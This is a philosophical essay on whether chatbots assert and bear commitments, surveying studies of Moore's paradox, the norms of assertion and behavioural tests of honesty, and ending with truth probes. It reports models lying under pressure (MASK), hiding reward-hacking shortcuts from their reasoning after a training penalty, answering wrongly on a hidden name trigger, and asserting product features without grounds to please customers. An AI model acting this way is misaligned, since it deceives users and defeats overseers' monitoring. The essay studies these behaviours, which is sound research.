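The argument starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's point that a correlation by itself can fit more than one causal explanation. Tiehen illustrates this with church records from Murcia in Spain, which show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The prayers might have caused the rain, but the economists who studied the records believe that droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain.

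Tiehen would reach a different verdict about a system whose designers had built in causal assumptions before training. He also acknowledges ways to resist the argument without changing the system. Some psychologists think we understand other people by simulating them in our own minds, not by applying a causal theory. Some philosophers think asserting something means expressing a belief, which a speaker might do without having the concept of belief.

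The second step looks doubtful for current systems. Pearl's point concerns a system that only observes, whereas a model that writes software can change one line, run the program and see what happens. If developers train it on the results, it learns from interventions as well as correlations. The fifth step also seems too strong. A student in an oral exam who says that Canberra is the capital of Australia doesn't intend to make the examiner believe it, since he obviously already does. She has still asserted it, and she would have lost a mark for saying Sydney.

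Tiehen also has to explain why models do well on tests of reasoning about minds. In one study, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions involving six layers of mental states (what I know that you believe that I want, and so on), compared with 82% for people. Tiehen replies that a model can learn how words such as "belief" and "want" are related in text without having a theory of the states they describe. Moore's paradox can help test this suggestion, because someone could judge a Moore-paradoxical sentence either by thinking about the speaker or by recalling a rule about such sentences.

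### What models know about the norms of assertion

In their October 2026 study, Zheng and colleagues invented a speaker called Robin, who makes statements such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." They asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families whether what Robin said made sense. Each model answered both with and without reasoning first. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and more often than contradictions, as people do. No family of models accepted the sentences more often when they were reworded.

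The models accepted the odd sentence more often when Robin was reading its first half aloud from a worksheet, by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. The classroom setting alone doesn't explain this rise, because it raised acceptance of the ordinary sentences by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. The researchers also had Robin say in class, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", when her worksheet said something else. Acceptance of this sentence fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. The models therefore accepted the odd sentence mostly because Robin was reading it, not simply because they had become more lenient.

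Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached their judgements by reasoning about the speaker. They described twelve situations that Robin might be in and asked each model how likely she would be to say various sentences in each situation. Separately, they gave the model a sentence and asked which situations Robin might be in. If a model interprets a sentence by reasoning about what a speaker would say, its two sets of answers should match.

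Suppose Robin has checked that a high glass walkway is safe, but it frightens her and she believes it is unsafe. If people should assert only what they believe, she may say that it is unsafe. If they should assert only what their evidence justifies, she may say, "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it is." The Qwen, Gemma and Claude models' predictions of what Robin would say mostly fit the rule about belief. In a case like this one, most of them ruled out the sentence "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet when given that sentence, the same models answered that Robin might be in this situation.

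Such mismatches were common. With reasoning on, each family accepted, on average, between 27% and 58% of the situations in which it had ruled the sentence out. With reasoning off, each accepted between 2% and 34%. Of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting (twelve models, each with reasoning on and off), only four had no mismatch of any kind.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they relied on a rule instead. Across 1,741 samples, 47% named Moore's paradox. When the prompt gave no context, 70% rejected the sentence by citing a rule, either by naming the paradox or stating that a sincere assertion implies belief. None reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. In the situation where fear overrode the evidence, Claude Haiku 5.5 cited the rule every time and rejected the sentence about half the time, although Zheng and colleagues think the context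 makes it acceptable. They conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

The mismatches are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. People often have to interpret remarks they would never make themselves. If a friend said that a walkway was safe but that she didn't believe it, you could sensibly guess that her feelings conflicted with her evidence. The recurring appeals to a rule are stronger evidence, though Zheng and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer.

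Recalling a rule is also a way of knowing it. A driver who learned from a manual that she must give way at a roundabout knows the rule, even if she has never thought about why it exists. The models seem to know that a sincere assertion represents the speaker as believing what she says. They are less reliable at working out what this implies in unusual cases.

Even a model that knew the norms of assertion perfectly might not be bound by them. A television commentator may know the offside rule better than the players do, but she can't be offside, because she isn't in the match. A model could also be bound by norms it doesn't know, just as a tourist who has never heard of a town's parking rules may still owe the fine. All the questions were about what Robin might say, and none tested what the model would be responsible for when making its own assertions, so no score could have shown whether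 the norms bind the models.

### Being bound by the norms

Several critics who work from Brandom's account of assertion think a model is more like a commentator on a game than a player in it. *Asymmetric Communication*, by Enzo Fenoglio, argues that a model's outputs enter people's scorekeeping although the model keeps no score. When a chatbot tells a user that a bridge is safe, the user decides whether to believe it and what follows from it, and only people answer for the consequences. On Fenoglio's view, a more capable chatbot would not change this, because a speaker can undertake a commitment only if it has a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction it, and where it bears the consequences of losing its entitlements.

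Improving the chatbot's behaviour would therefore not be enough to change the verdict. People would have to change the institutions around it, and Fenoglio leaves open whether doing so could give an artificial system the required position.

Fenoglio's claim that only the human side enforces correctness is hard to reconcile with chatbots that dispute what users tell them. If Samir misreads the sign by the bridge, the chatbot may correct him. Fenoglio could answer that the correction has no force until Samir accepts it, but much the same is true when Olga corrects him. The difference must be that Samir owes Olga an answer but owes the chatbot nothing. This is close to Almotahari's view of closing a browser tab.

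Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, argues that models respond to the wrong kind of norm and so only simulate assertion. A person learns what follows from a claim and what would count against it, whereas a model learns which words tend to occur together. Sambrotta calls a model's outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although nobody in the exchange can undertake the commitment. Sambrotta also rejects the comparison with toddlers, because a toddler partly grasps the norms of assertion, while a model responds to different norms altogether. The verdict would change for a system that could undertake commitments and answer for them within the practice of giving reasons.

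The contrast between the two kinds of norm seems too sharp. A neuroscientist could describe how Olga learned to argue entirely in terms of connections between brain cells, and Olga would still have learned what follows from what. Similarly, we can't tell from a statistical description of a model which norms the model responds to. If trainers reward a model for withdrawing refuted claims, it learns more than which words occur together.

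In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton more readily accepts that models take part in conversation. Leighton calls models "norm-sensitive" because they keep track of what follows from what and adjust when users correct them. Their outputs are "commitment-apt", meaning that people can treat them as claims, draw conclusions from them and challenge them. But models are not "norm-responsible", because they don't recognise themselves as bound by what they have said. Responsibility stays with the people who develop, deploy and use them.

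Leighton would reach a different verdict about a system that identified its earlier reasoning as its own, treated it as limiting what it could say later, and defended, revised or retracted it when a conflict arose. Current chatbots may conclude in one conversation that an action is right and in another that it is wrong, without any pressure to reconcile the two. Engineers could presumably build a system that looked for and resolved such conflicts. Leighton would still ask whether it recognised the commitments as its own or had only learned to behave as if it did, and it isn't clear how an observer could tell.

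However, speakers don't always recognise their commitments at the time. Olga hadn't noticed that her 18-tonne limit also covered a 15-tonne lorry, but she was still at fault for denying it. Leighton can reply that she was able to recognise the commitment once Samir pointed it out. That makes the ability to recognise commitments more important than awareness of each one.

### Who would bear the commitment

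If Samir damages his lorry on the bridge, he will want to know whom to complain to. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that there may be nobody. A speaker who asserts something makes a commitment to particular people, and owes them an apology or an excuse if the assertion is false. Löhr imagines a household assistant that tells its user in Amsterdam that a film starts at eight, when that is the time in Hong Kong. The assistant seems to owe her an apology, but it doesn't seem capable of bearing responsibility. Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak, and we have no words for what they do, or we need a broader notion of responsibility. He prefers the broader notion.

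"The chatbot" could refer to the weights, a single conversation, the assistant character, or the company that provides it, so we need to know which one is meant.

The weights are a poor candidate for the thing that an assertion commits. The same weights may produce an answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia in one conversation and a story in which a tourist learns that the capital is Sydney in another. Even outside fiction, they will produce conflicting answers for different users on the same day. If every answer committed the weights, they would have incompatible commitments on many subjects and would not be entitled to any of them.

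A single conversation has a clearer record. But suppose the chatbot tells Samir on Monday that the bridge can carry ten tonnes, then tells him on Tuesday, in a new chat with no access to Monday's, that the limit is 7.5 tonnes. If each conversation is a separate speaker, neither speaker has contradicted itself, and if Samir deletes Monday's chat, the speaker who made the first claim no longer exists. But Samir would reasonably think he had talked to the same assistant on both days.

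Forgetting a claim doesn't normally end a commitment to it. A man who loses his memory still owes the money he borrowed last week, and he can accept the debt when the bank shows him his signature. If a user pastes a model's answer from Monday into a new chat on Tuesday, the model can't reliably tell it from one the user made up. The models Huang and Zhang tested often stood by verdicts that the researchers had planted in the transcript. For Monday's commitment to carry over to the new chat, the model would need both the text and something like a signature to show that the answer was its own.

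Developers could give a model its own record of what it has said, though Leighton objects that a system can retrieve its earlier statements without treating them as binding. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested a related question in a simulated workplace where AI agents made promises in group chats. Normally, only the person who received a promise can release the speaker from it. Smaller models kept promises even after that person had released them, while larger models, or those that reasoned first, dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models took up a promise again when a bystander told them to. The models therefore often lost track of whom they owed a promise to, which is the feature of speech acts that Löhr emphasises.

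Once the models were told the rule about who can release a promise, they stopped deferring to the wrong people. An agent that had the rule could also use its own ledger to track which promises were still in force. The setting was scripted, and most runs used a single sample without reasoning, but the results suggest that a lasting record can give a system some of the continuity that separate chats lack.

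The speaker might also be the assistant character. In 2023, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot's behaviour as role play. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which the model has supposedly thought of an object. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. A human player would have chosen an object at the start, but the model was only playing the part of someone who had.

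Role play doesn't automatically cancel commitment. An actor playing a doctor on stage isn't answerable for his lines, but if he poses as a doctor at a clinic, he is answerable for what he tells patients. A user who asks a chatbot to play a pirate has agreed to a pretence, unlike someone who only wants to know whether he can cross a bridge.

Williams and Bayne discuss Fintan Mallory's "fictionalist" account, on which talking to a chatbot is always a kind of make-believe and the chatbot is a prop, like a cardboard box that children pretend is a fire engine. They object that this leaves too little difference between a chatbot and a pocket calculator. The account also leaves out that, while children don't rely on the box to put out a real fire, people do rely on a chatbot's answers, as Samir does when he drives a real lorry over the bridge.

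The difficulty with role play is therefore finding someone behind the role who can be held to what it says. The patients at the clinic can sue the actor. Behind the assistant there are only weights, which could equally produce a pirate or a liar, and a character can't pay for a damaged lorry. But somebody else can take on commitments under a character's name. A newspaper might publish an advice column for decades under one invented name while different journalists write it. Readers can hold the column to what it said last year, and the newspaper prints the corrections.

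Philip Nickel suggested that responsibility for a machine's speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. He compared the machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour, so that the request she makes is his. Williams and Bayne reply that a typical chatbot has no one in the father's position, since nobody decided what it should say to a particular user. They allow that some systems do have someone in that position. In an example from Green and Michel, a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses every fine it issues.

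Olga could do the same by telling drivers they can rely on whatever the chatbot says about the bridge. She would then be answerable for its statements, even ones she had never seen, and Samir could complain to her. The chatbot wouldn't need interests, a theory of mind or a position of its own for this, because the commitment would be Olga's.

A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot usually hasn't endorsed its particular answers. If the chatbot misinforms Samir, he may reasonably blame the company for selling an unreliable product, but the company never considered whether his bridge is safe, so it can't give him reasons for thinking it was. The chatbot can give him reasons, but it can't pay for the lorry and may lose nothing by having been wrong. On Marsili's definition, a speaker who asserts something accepts both liability to blame and the duty to give reasons. Neither party here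 accepts both, since the company has at most the liability and the chatbot at most the duty.

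## What behavioural tests can show about a model's commitments

A chatbot can have a duty to give reasons only if it is able to give them, and researchers can test whether it is. They can also test for the other things we expect of someone who stands by a claim. Such a person gives the same answer when the question is reworded, accepts what follows from the claim, keeps it when a challenger has no argument, and withdraws it when shown that she is wrong. She also relies on the claim in her own plans, and makes it only with adequate grounds. These tests can show whether a model behaves like a speaker whose claims are worth relying on, but they can't settle who should pay for Samir's lorry.

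### Agreement across ways of asking

A good test of consistency includes negations, because a model that agrees with whatever it reads would pass a test in which every rewording called for "Yes". Such a model will say "Yes" to both "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Is it false that Canberra is the capital of Australia?", which call for opposite answers.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used repeated questions to tell lies from mistakes. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They asked a model about the fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they added two indirect questions. If the answers agreed, they recorded the shared answer as the model's belief. They also gave the model a reason to say something else, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal, and counted its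 statement as a lie if it contradicted the recorded belief.

The ten listed models, all from early 2025 or earlier, lied in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2) of the examples. Models trained with more computing power knew more of the facts but did not lie less. The rank correlation of computing power with accuracy was 0.87, and with honesty it was −0.60.

The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie. If a model's neutral answers disagree, Ren and colleagues record that it has no belief, so its answer under pressure can't count as a lie. A model that answered every neutral question at random would therefore score as almost perfectly honest, even though its answers would show no commitment to anything. To judge commitment, the share of facts on which a model answers consistently matters as much as the share of lies. Larger models answered consistently on a larger share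 of facts.

A lie also doesn't show that a commitment is missing, since a liar is answerable for what she says. The benchmark does show that a model will make a claim in one setting and deny it in another. A single speaker who made both statements would have to give one up. But some of the prompts ask for text that will deceive a third party, and there the model is more like a speechwriter, who may be doing something wrong by drafting a false speech, though it is the politician delivering it who makes the assertion.

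In a follow-up, the researchers took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier statement was true. Its answers matched the researchers' own verdicts in 83.6% of cases, so GPT-4o would usually disown a false statement once it was no longer under pressure. This is some evidence that it can withdraw claims, though that would be little help to anyone who had already relied on the press statement.

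### Accepting consequences

No speaker notices every consequence of what she says, so a fair test uses consequences she can easily recognise. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) do this with logical proofs in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. On Brandom's account, a speaker must not deny what her claims commit her to, so a model that writes a proof should accept each step when asked about it separately.

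Researchers gave nine leading models 300 problems and checked the proofs by computer. When a proof contained a faulty inference, they picked one such step and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. For example, GPT-5.2 had derived A15 from "A16 or A15", which is like concluding that a footballer was born in Nice because he was born in either Lyon or Nice. When asked about this step alone, GPT-5.2 rejected it and gave a counterexample. All nine models rejected every faulty step they were shown. Their average difficulty ratings for these questions ranged from 1.15 to 1.74 on a scale from 1 to 5.

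The number of proofs in which a model contradicted itself like this ranged from 58 for GPT-5.2 to 161 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arkoudas and Batzoglou convert the counts into an "epistemic stability index". If *f* is the fraction of proofs with a conflict, the index is

1 − log(1 + 5*f*) / log 6

The index runs from 0, for a model with a conflict in every proof, to 1, for a model with no conflicts. Because of the logarithm, the first few conflicts lower the score more than later ones. GPT-5.2 scores 0.62, and the chance that one of its proofs conflicts with its separate judgements is 58 in 300, or about 19%. The researchers conclude from the score that the chance is nearly 40%, but the logarithm means that the index is not a probability. Going by the counts, only two of the nine models are more likely than not to contradict themselves in a given proof, though the researchers say that more than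 half are. The true rates could be somewhat higher, because the researchers asked only about faulty steps, and a model might also reject some of its correct ones.

Even 19% is a lot for errors that the model itself classes as trivial. The errors look like slips, though, because a model that followed a deviant rule for "or" would have defended the step when asked about it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou draw a similar contrast with human beginners, who tend to make the same mistake wherever the question comes up.

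It is less clear what the models would do about the conflict, because they judged the steps in a fresh query and nobody told them the steps were their own. To test whether a model would give up one of its two judgements, researchers would have to show it both. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that unstable models may be easier to correct, because they already have the knowledge to find their mistakes. If so, a model with a low score could still be good at correcting its proofs once someone pointed out the faulty line.

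### Standing firm and backing down

A tester has to challenge both right and wrong answers, with and without good reasons, and compare how often the model gives way. A model that gives way to 80% of challenges, whatever its first answer was, would do well if only its mistakes were challenged, but it would also withdraw 80% of its correct answers. A model that never gives way would pass every test of firmness but withdraw none of its mistakes. When a user voiced a contrary opinion, Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones, so by this standard it did worse than a model that gave way at random.

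The tester also has to decide which challenges give a reason to change one's mind. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the user first asks whether the model is sure and then says that reliable sources contradict it. A model counts as holding its claim only if it maintains the claim after both challenges. The first gives no reason to change one's mind, but the second gives a weak one, and a sensible speaker might at least ask which sources they are. Scoring the two challenges separately would make a better test of commitment.

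Speakers sometimes withdraw a claim before anybody objects. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examined whether models that had just given a wrong answer would immediately say it was wrong. They could but seldom did, even when they could recognise the mistake in a separate conversation. Much as with the proofs, the models' ability to recognise a false claim had little influence on what they said in the conversation where they had made it.

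Firmness is easier to study when researchers know where a claim came from. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Their most successful method was to train the model on a mix of ordinary web pages and 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the false fact were true. For comparison, they gave a copy without this training a persuasive prompt that stated the same fact.

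A second model then argued against the implanted fact over four turns, pointing out contradictions. The trained copies mostly kept defending the fact, except when it was among the most absurd, whereas the prompted copies often abandoned it. The trained copies also often tried to persuade the second model with supporting details from the invented documents. Asking a trained model to think longer and more critically made no consistent difference. One model wrote that 350°F was the usual advice but still chose 450°F.

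Slocum and colleagues treat this firmness as a sign of deep belief. As a sign of commitment to truth, it is ambiguous. The opponent was right and had given arguments, but to the trained model, the documents were much like its other sources on baking. A cook whose recipe books all gave 450°F would be justified in repeating that figure, and might reasonably distrust a stranger who told her that all of them were wrong. Whether she should back down depends on what the stranger can show her, so a tester has to judge the quality of the arguments as well as count how often the model backs down.

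### Acting on the claim

Acting on a claim is better evidence of belief than of commitment, since Olga would be answerable for what she told drivers about the bridge even if she never sent her own lorries over it. But acting on a claim also shows whether a speaker reasons from it, and a speaker who never did so would defend it poorly.

Slocum and colleagues tested this with tasks that never mentioned the implanted fact. They asked the cake model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, a cost that depends on how hot the ovens run. Across 24 false facts, the models trained on documents usually relied on the implanted fact, though the most absurd facts were again the exception.

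The prompted models also acted on the claims in their work, although many of them abandoned the same claims in the debate. A model can therefore act on a claim that it won't defend, so an action test alone isn't enough to tell whether the model believes the claim or is going along with a premise.

Performance in one kind of task also did not guarantee performance in another. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text containing the law and asked what was wrong, it correctly identified the law as false. If it had asserted the law to a student in the first task, it would have had to retract the assertion in the second.

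In the later study with facts in the prompt, researchers tried to make one model act on any claim it was given. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with a marked statement of the relevant fact before each document, and then gave it marked statements of new facts. They counted a response as showing belief if it relied on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When challenged, the model gave up the new facts more readily than models trained separately on each one. The researchers warn that behaviour alone can't show that the model believes these facts, and when they say it does, they mean only that it behaves as if it does.

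### Asserting with adequate grounds

Guesses are easier to detect when they turn out wrong. A driver who crosses the bridge safely may never learn that Olga only guessed at its limit. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge on which a model can decline to answer. In November 2026, the firm reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October 2026, it had reported a figure of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

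"Guessed" is a little strong for some of these answers. A student who remembers the wrong date from a good textbook had grounds for her answer. The figures also leave out guesses that happened to be right. But such cases are unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between 59% and 4%. The two models probably differ in how readily they answer when they have little to go on.

The simulated shop in *Machine Bullshit* allowed closer control because Liang and colleagues decided what the sales assistant knew. In some scenarios, they didn't tell it whether a product had the feature the customer wanted. Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of these cases before it was trained for immediate customer satisfaction, and in 84.5% afterwards. The model also became more accurate about products that did have the feature, describing them correctly in 97.8% of cases, up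 from 87.5%. A tester who had looked only at those products would have concluded that the training had improved the model.

The customers' ratings would also have misled the tester, since the share of perfect scores rose to more than 80%. The better measure is how closely the assistant's claims depended on its information, which fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

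Grounds can be stronger or weaker, so a careful speaker also matches the strength of her claim to the strength of her grounds. *The Polite Liar* points out that a well-calibrated model may not do this. For instance, a model that gives 50 answers a probability of 70% each is well calibrated on them if 35 are right. It could still state all 50 as plain facts, leaving users unable to tell which ones to check. The essay also reports that a chatbot gave the exact time in Tokyo without access to a clock, then apologised when the user pointed this out. It was right to withdraw the claim, but it had never been entitled to make it.

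Hedging can also be a habit. *Saying More Than They Know* compared 225 argumentative essays by experts, other people and language models. It distinguishes hedges that tie a doubt to some evidence, such as "some studies suggest", from phrases that merely sound cautious. The models' essays contained twice as many of these merely cautious-sounding phrases as the human essays. However, the models had been told to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", and the human writers had not. The method also compares a text's rhetoric with its own hedges without checking what evidence the writer had, so a modestly worded fabrication could score well.

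### Asking a model how firmly it would defend a claim

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, had models give each of their answers two ratings from 0 to 1. The first, *b*, was how likely the answer was to be true, and the second, *c*, was how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. The researchers call *c* − *b* the belief–commitment gap, which should be near zero for an honest speaker and large for a confident liar.

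The ratings for truth and defensibility differed as expected. On a set of ethically charged scenarios, when the researchers told Qwen3-32B to give a false answer that appeared honest, it rated its deceptive answers 0.07 for truth and 0.44 for defensibility. When they also told it to convey as much certainty as possible, the truth rating stayed about the same, at 0.05, but the defensibility rating rose to 0.85. Other tests put the models under pressure without asking for falsehoods. In those tests, two models rated their deceptive answers higher for defensibility than for truth, by an average of between 0.03 and 0.31, and rated their other answers slightly lower for defensibility than for truth.

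Both numbers are self-reports that the models gave with their answers. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that a high *c* does not show that a model would keep its answer when challenged. The models were also asked how well they *could* defend the claim, taking into account how coherent and persuasive the answer is. A debater could give a high rating to a motion that she would drop as soon as the debate ended. The jump to 0.85 came after an instruction to report high confidence, so it may reflect compliance with that instruction more than readiness to argue. A better test would challenge the model and compare its rating with what it then does.

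The ratings still have some use. When readers compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, in 78% of cases they said they would sooner follow the one with the higher *c*, so *c* partly reflects how convincing an answer is. The truth rating, *b*, was better at exposing deception. In one set of scenarios, a randomly chosen deceptive answer from Qwen had a lower *b* than a randomly chosen honest one about 88% of the time, compared with 73% for *c*.

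But this depends on the model rating its false answers as unlikely to be true. The researchers also tested models trained to answer factual questions wrongly whenever the message contained a woman's name. Two of these models gave their false answers average ratings of 0.84 and 0.87 for truth. We can't tell from the ratings whether the training had changed what the models took to be true in those conversations or had taught them to rate a false answer as they would a true one.

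### Why a pass may prove little

A model's training text contains many examples of people defending claims, qualifying them and taking them back. A model that had only learned to continue such text plausibly, with no commitment to its own earlier claims, would usually do these things in the right places too. If a user proved that its answer to a sum was wrong, it would probably admit the mistake, because people usually do so in such conversations. Imitation and commitment would both produce this behaviour, so observing it does not help much to tell them apart.

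We can put invented numbers on this. Suppose that we think it equally likely that a model is really committed to its claims and that it only imitates people who are. A committed model would pass a certain test with probability 0.95, and an imitator with probability 0.90. After a pass, the probability that the model is committed is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

which is hardly more than the 0.50 we started with. Now suppose that a committed model would pass a different test with probability 0.90 but an imitator only with probability 0.30. A pass then raises the probability to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 0.75. The second test is much more informative, although a committed model is slightly more likely to fail it.

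Failures can be informative even when passes are not. On the first test, a committed model fails with probability 0.05 and an imitator with probability 0.10, so a single failure lowers the probability of commitment from 0.50 to 0.33. Ten passes on independent tests as easy as the first would raise it only to about 0.63, and real tests are seldom independent. For example, a model that has learned how people concede a point about sums has probably also learned how they concede one about capital cities.

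A test of the second kind requires a situation in which standing by a claim differs from saying the most natural thing. Suppose a chatbot tells Samir that an invented bridge can carry 10 tonnes. Fifty messages later, Samir mentions that he is late, that his lorry weighs 12 tonnes and that he would love a short cut. The shortest route crosses the bridge, so the natural way to help would be to recommend it. Because the bridge is invented, the model can't have learned about it in training, and the claim is now far back in the conversation. If the chatbot sends him round by the main road and gives the weight limit as its reason, it has let the earlier claim restrict what it says now, even though recommending the bridge would have pleased him more.

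The pressure prompts and the simulated shop are partly tests of this kind, because they set what a model has said or been told against what its audience wants. But nobody knows how often an imitator would pass such a test. The 0.30 is made up, and the real figure would depend on how good the imitator was. A model trained on many long conversations between careful people might also remember the bridge. As models get better at continuing text, a test that once separated the two possibilities may stop doing so.

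### When training rewards the sign

Penalising a model for admitting to shortcuts may reduce the admissions without reducing the shortcuts. Google described a relevant case in its October 2026 report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

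Before this training, a page of reasoning that mentioned no shortcut was fairly good evidence that the model had not taken one. It was much weaker evidence afterwards, because training had made the model more likely to leave a shortcut out of its reasoning even when it had taken one. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Any mark of commitment could lose its value in the same way. If a developer rewarded a model for holding its answer whenever a user said "Are you sure?", the model might learn to check its answers more carefully, or only to hold its answer after those three words. It would pass the test either way. The researchers who trained a model to act on facts in its prompt later rewarded it for relying on a marked fact without naming the prompt as its source. The model then mentioned the source less often, as intended. They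 warn that it may have learned only to stop mentioning the source, and that training against their own measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust.

A behaviour can still be a sign of commitment to truth even if training rewarded it. Parents teach children to apologise by insisting on the words, and many children come to mean them. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, further training made models better at withdrawing wrong answers, and evidence from inside the models suggests that this was mainly because they had become better at telling which of their answers were wrong. But a behaviour is better evidence when nobody trained for it than when developers trained the model on similar tests, so testers need to know what the training rewarded. Outsiders often can't find this out.

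### Whether a stable pattern is enough

All this assumes that being committed differs from behaving in every way as if one were. Ren and colleagues avoid a similar dispute about belief by defining a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it is not under pressure to say something else. One could define commitment in the same way. On this view, a model that reliably defends its claims, accepts their consequences and withdraws them when refuted is committed to them, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is only imitating commitment.

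The reply is quite persuasive. Suppose a man keeps his promises only to impress a relative, and does so for forty years, even when it is expensive and she isn't there to see it. His neighbours might question his motives, but they couldn't say he had only imitated keeping his word. Similarly, if a model would answer for its claims in every circumstance, including new or inconvenient ones, it is hard to say what ability it would lack, even if it were imitating.

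Tests sample only a few circumstances, and the patterns they have found so far are not very stable. One model used a law of gravity that it could identify as false. Others wrote proofs containing steps that they identified as trivially wrong. Many of these models are small or out of date, and newer ones may do better. But even after a thousand good responses, a researcher still has to infer how the model would respond in other circumstances, and that inference is weak if an imitator without the commitment would probably have given the same responses.

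Stable behaviour isn't enough for commitment. A model that always changed its answer for Australia's capital from Canberra to Sydney after the user's third complaint would be regular, but it would not be standing by what it said. Someone who equates commitment with a stable pattern might reply that the pattern has to be of the right kind, but they would then need a standard from outside the pattern to say which kind that is.

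Being able to keep a commitment is also different from having made one. Suppose Olga installs two copies of the same chatbot. One answers the quarry's telephone, and she has told drivers they can rely on it. She uses the other to train new staff, who know that the bridges in the exercise are imaginary. Both copies say that a bridge can carry ten tonnes, defend the claim when questioned, and withdraw it when someone produces a better report. They would get the same results on every behavioural test, but only the first copy's answer gives anyone a right to complain if it is false.

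## Whether evidence from inside the model settles more

Two chatbots that give the same answers may produce them in different ways. When the quarry's chatbot tells Samir that the bridge can carry ten tonnes, it may have an internal state that marks this claim as true, or it may only be writing what people usually write at that point in such a conversation. Researchers with a copy of the weights can look for such a state directly.

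Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that researchers should look for evidence of a model's beliefs inside the model. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets or paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't collect the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, read and change every number inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and that the model uses to produce its text. Some critics say that a system trained only to predict text can't have such a mechanism. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that evolution selected people for reproducing, not for believing truths, yet people still track the truth about many things.

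### How a truth probe works

The usual tool is a probe that takes a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its next token) and estimates whether a sentence is true. Researchers build one as follows:

1. They collect sentences whose truth is settled, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", along with false ones, and label them.
2. They feed each sentence to the model and record the activations at one layer of the network, usually those for the last token.
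3. They fit a direction that separates the activations for true sentences from those for false ones. The simplest method subtracts the average for false sentences from the average for true ones.
4. They test the probe on new sentences about the same topic, and then on a different topic, such as medicines.

Suppose, unrealistically, that each sentence produces only two numbers. If the true sentences average (3, 1) and the false ones average (1, 2), the direction is the difference between them, (2, −1). A new sentence at (2, 1) scores 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. The true and false averages score 5 and 0, so the halfway mark is 2.5, and the probe classifies the new sentence as true because it scores above that.

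### What else the direction might represent

If a probe passes these tests, the activations carry information that separates the sentences labelled true from those labelled false. That information might not be about truth. Most texts would end "Riga is in" with "Latvia" rather than "Ecuador", so a probe might be detecting how surprising the last word is. It might also be detecting whether most people, or most scientists, accept the sentence.

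Testing a probe on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", exposes some of these confusions. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a test of an earlier probe that had been more than 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probe on some other negated sentences. Whatever the probe had detected did not reliably reverse when a sentence was negated.

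Truth is harder to separate from wide acceptance and from being easy to check online. Researchers need sentences whose truth nobody seriously disputes, and most of these are also widely accepted and easy to check. Popular misconceptions would help to separate truth from acceptance, but a model that gets them wrong may believe them rather than be tracking acceptance.

A method called contrast-consistent search does without labels, but it doesn't avoid the problem. It takes a sentence once with "Yes" after it and once with "No", and looks for a direction that gives the pair probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that add up to 1. Since 0.5 for both would satisfy this, the method also penalises indecision. For each pair it tries to minimise

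(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

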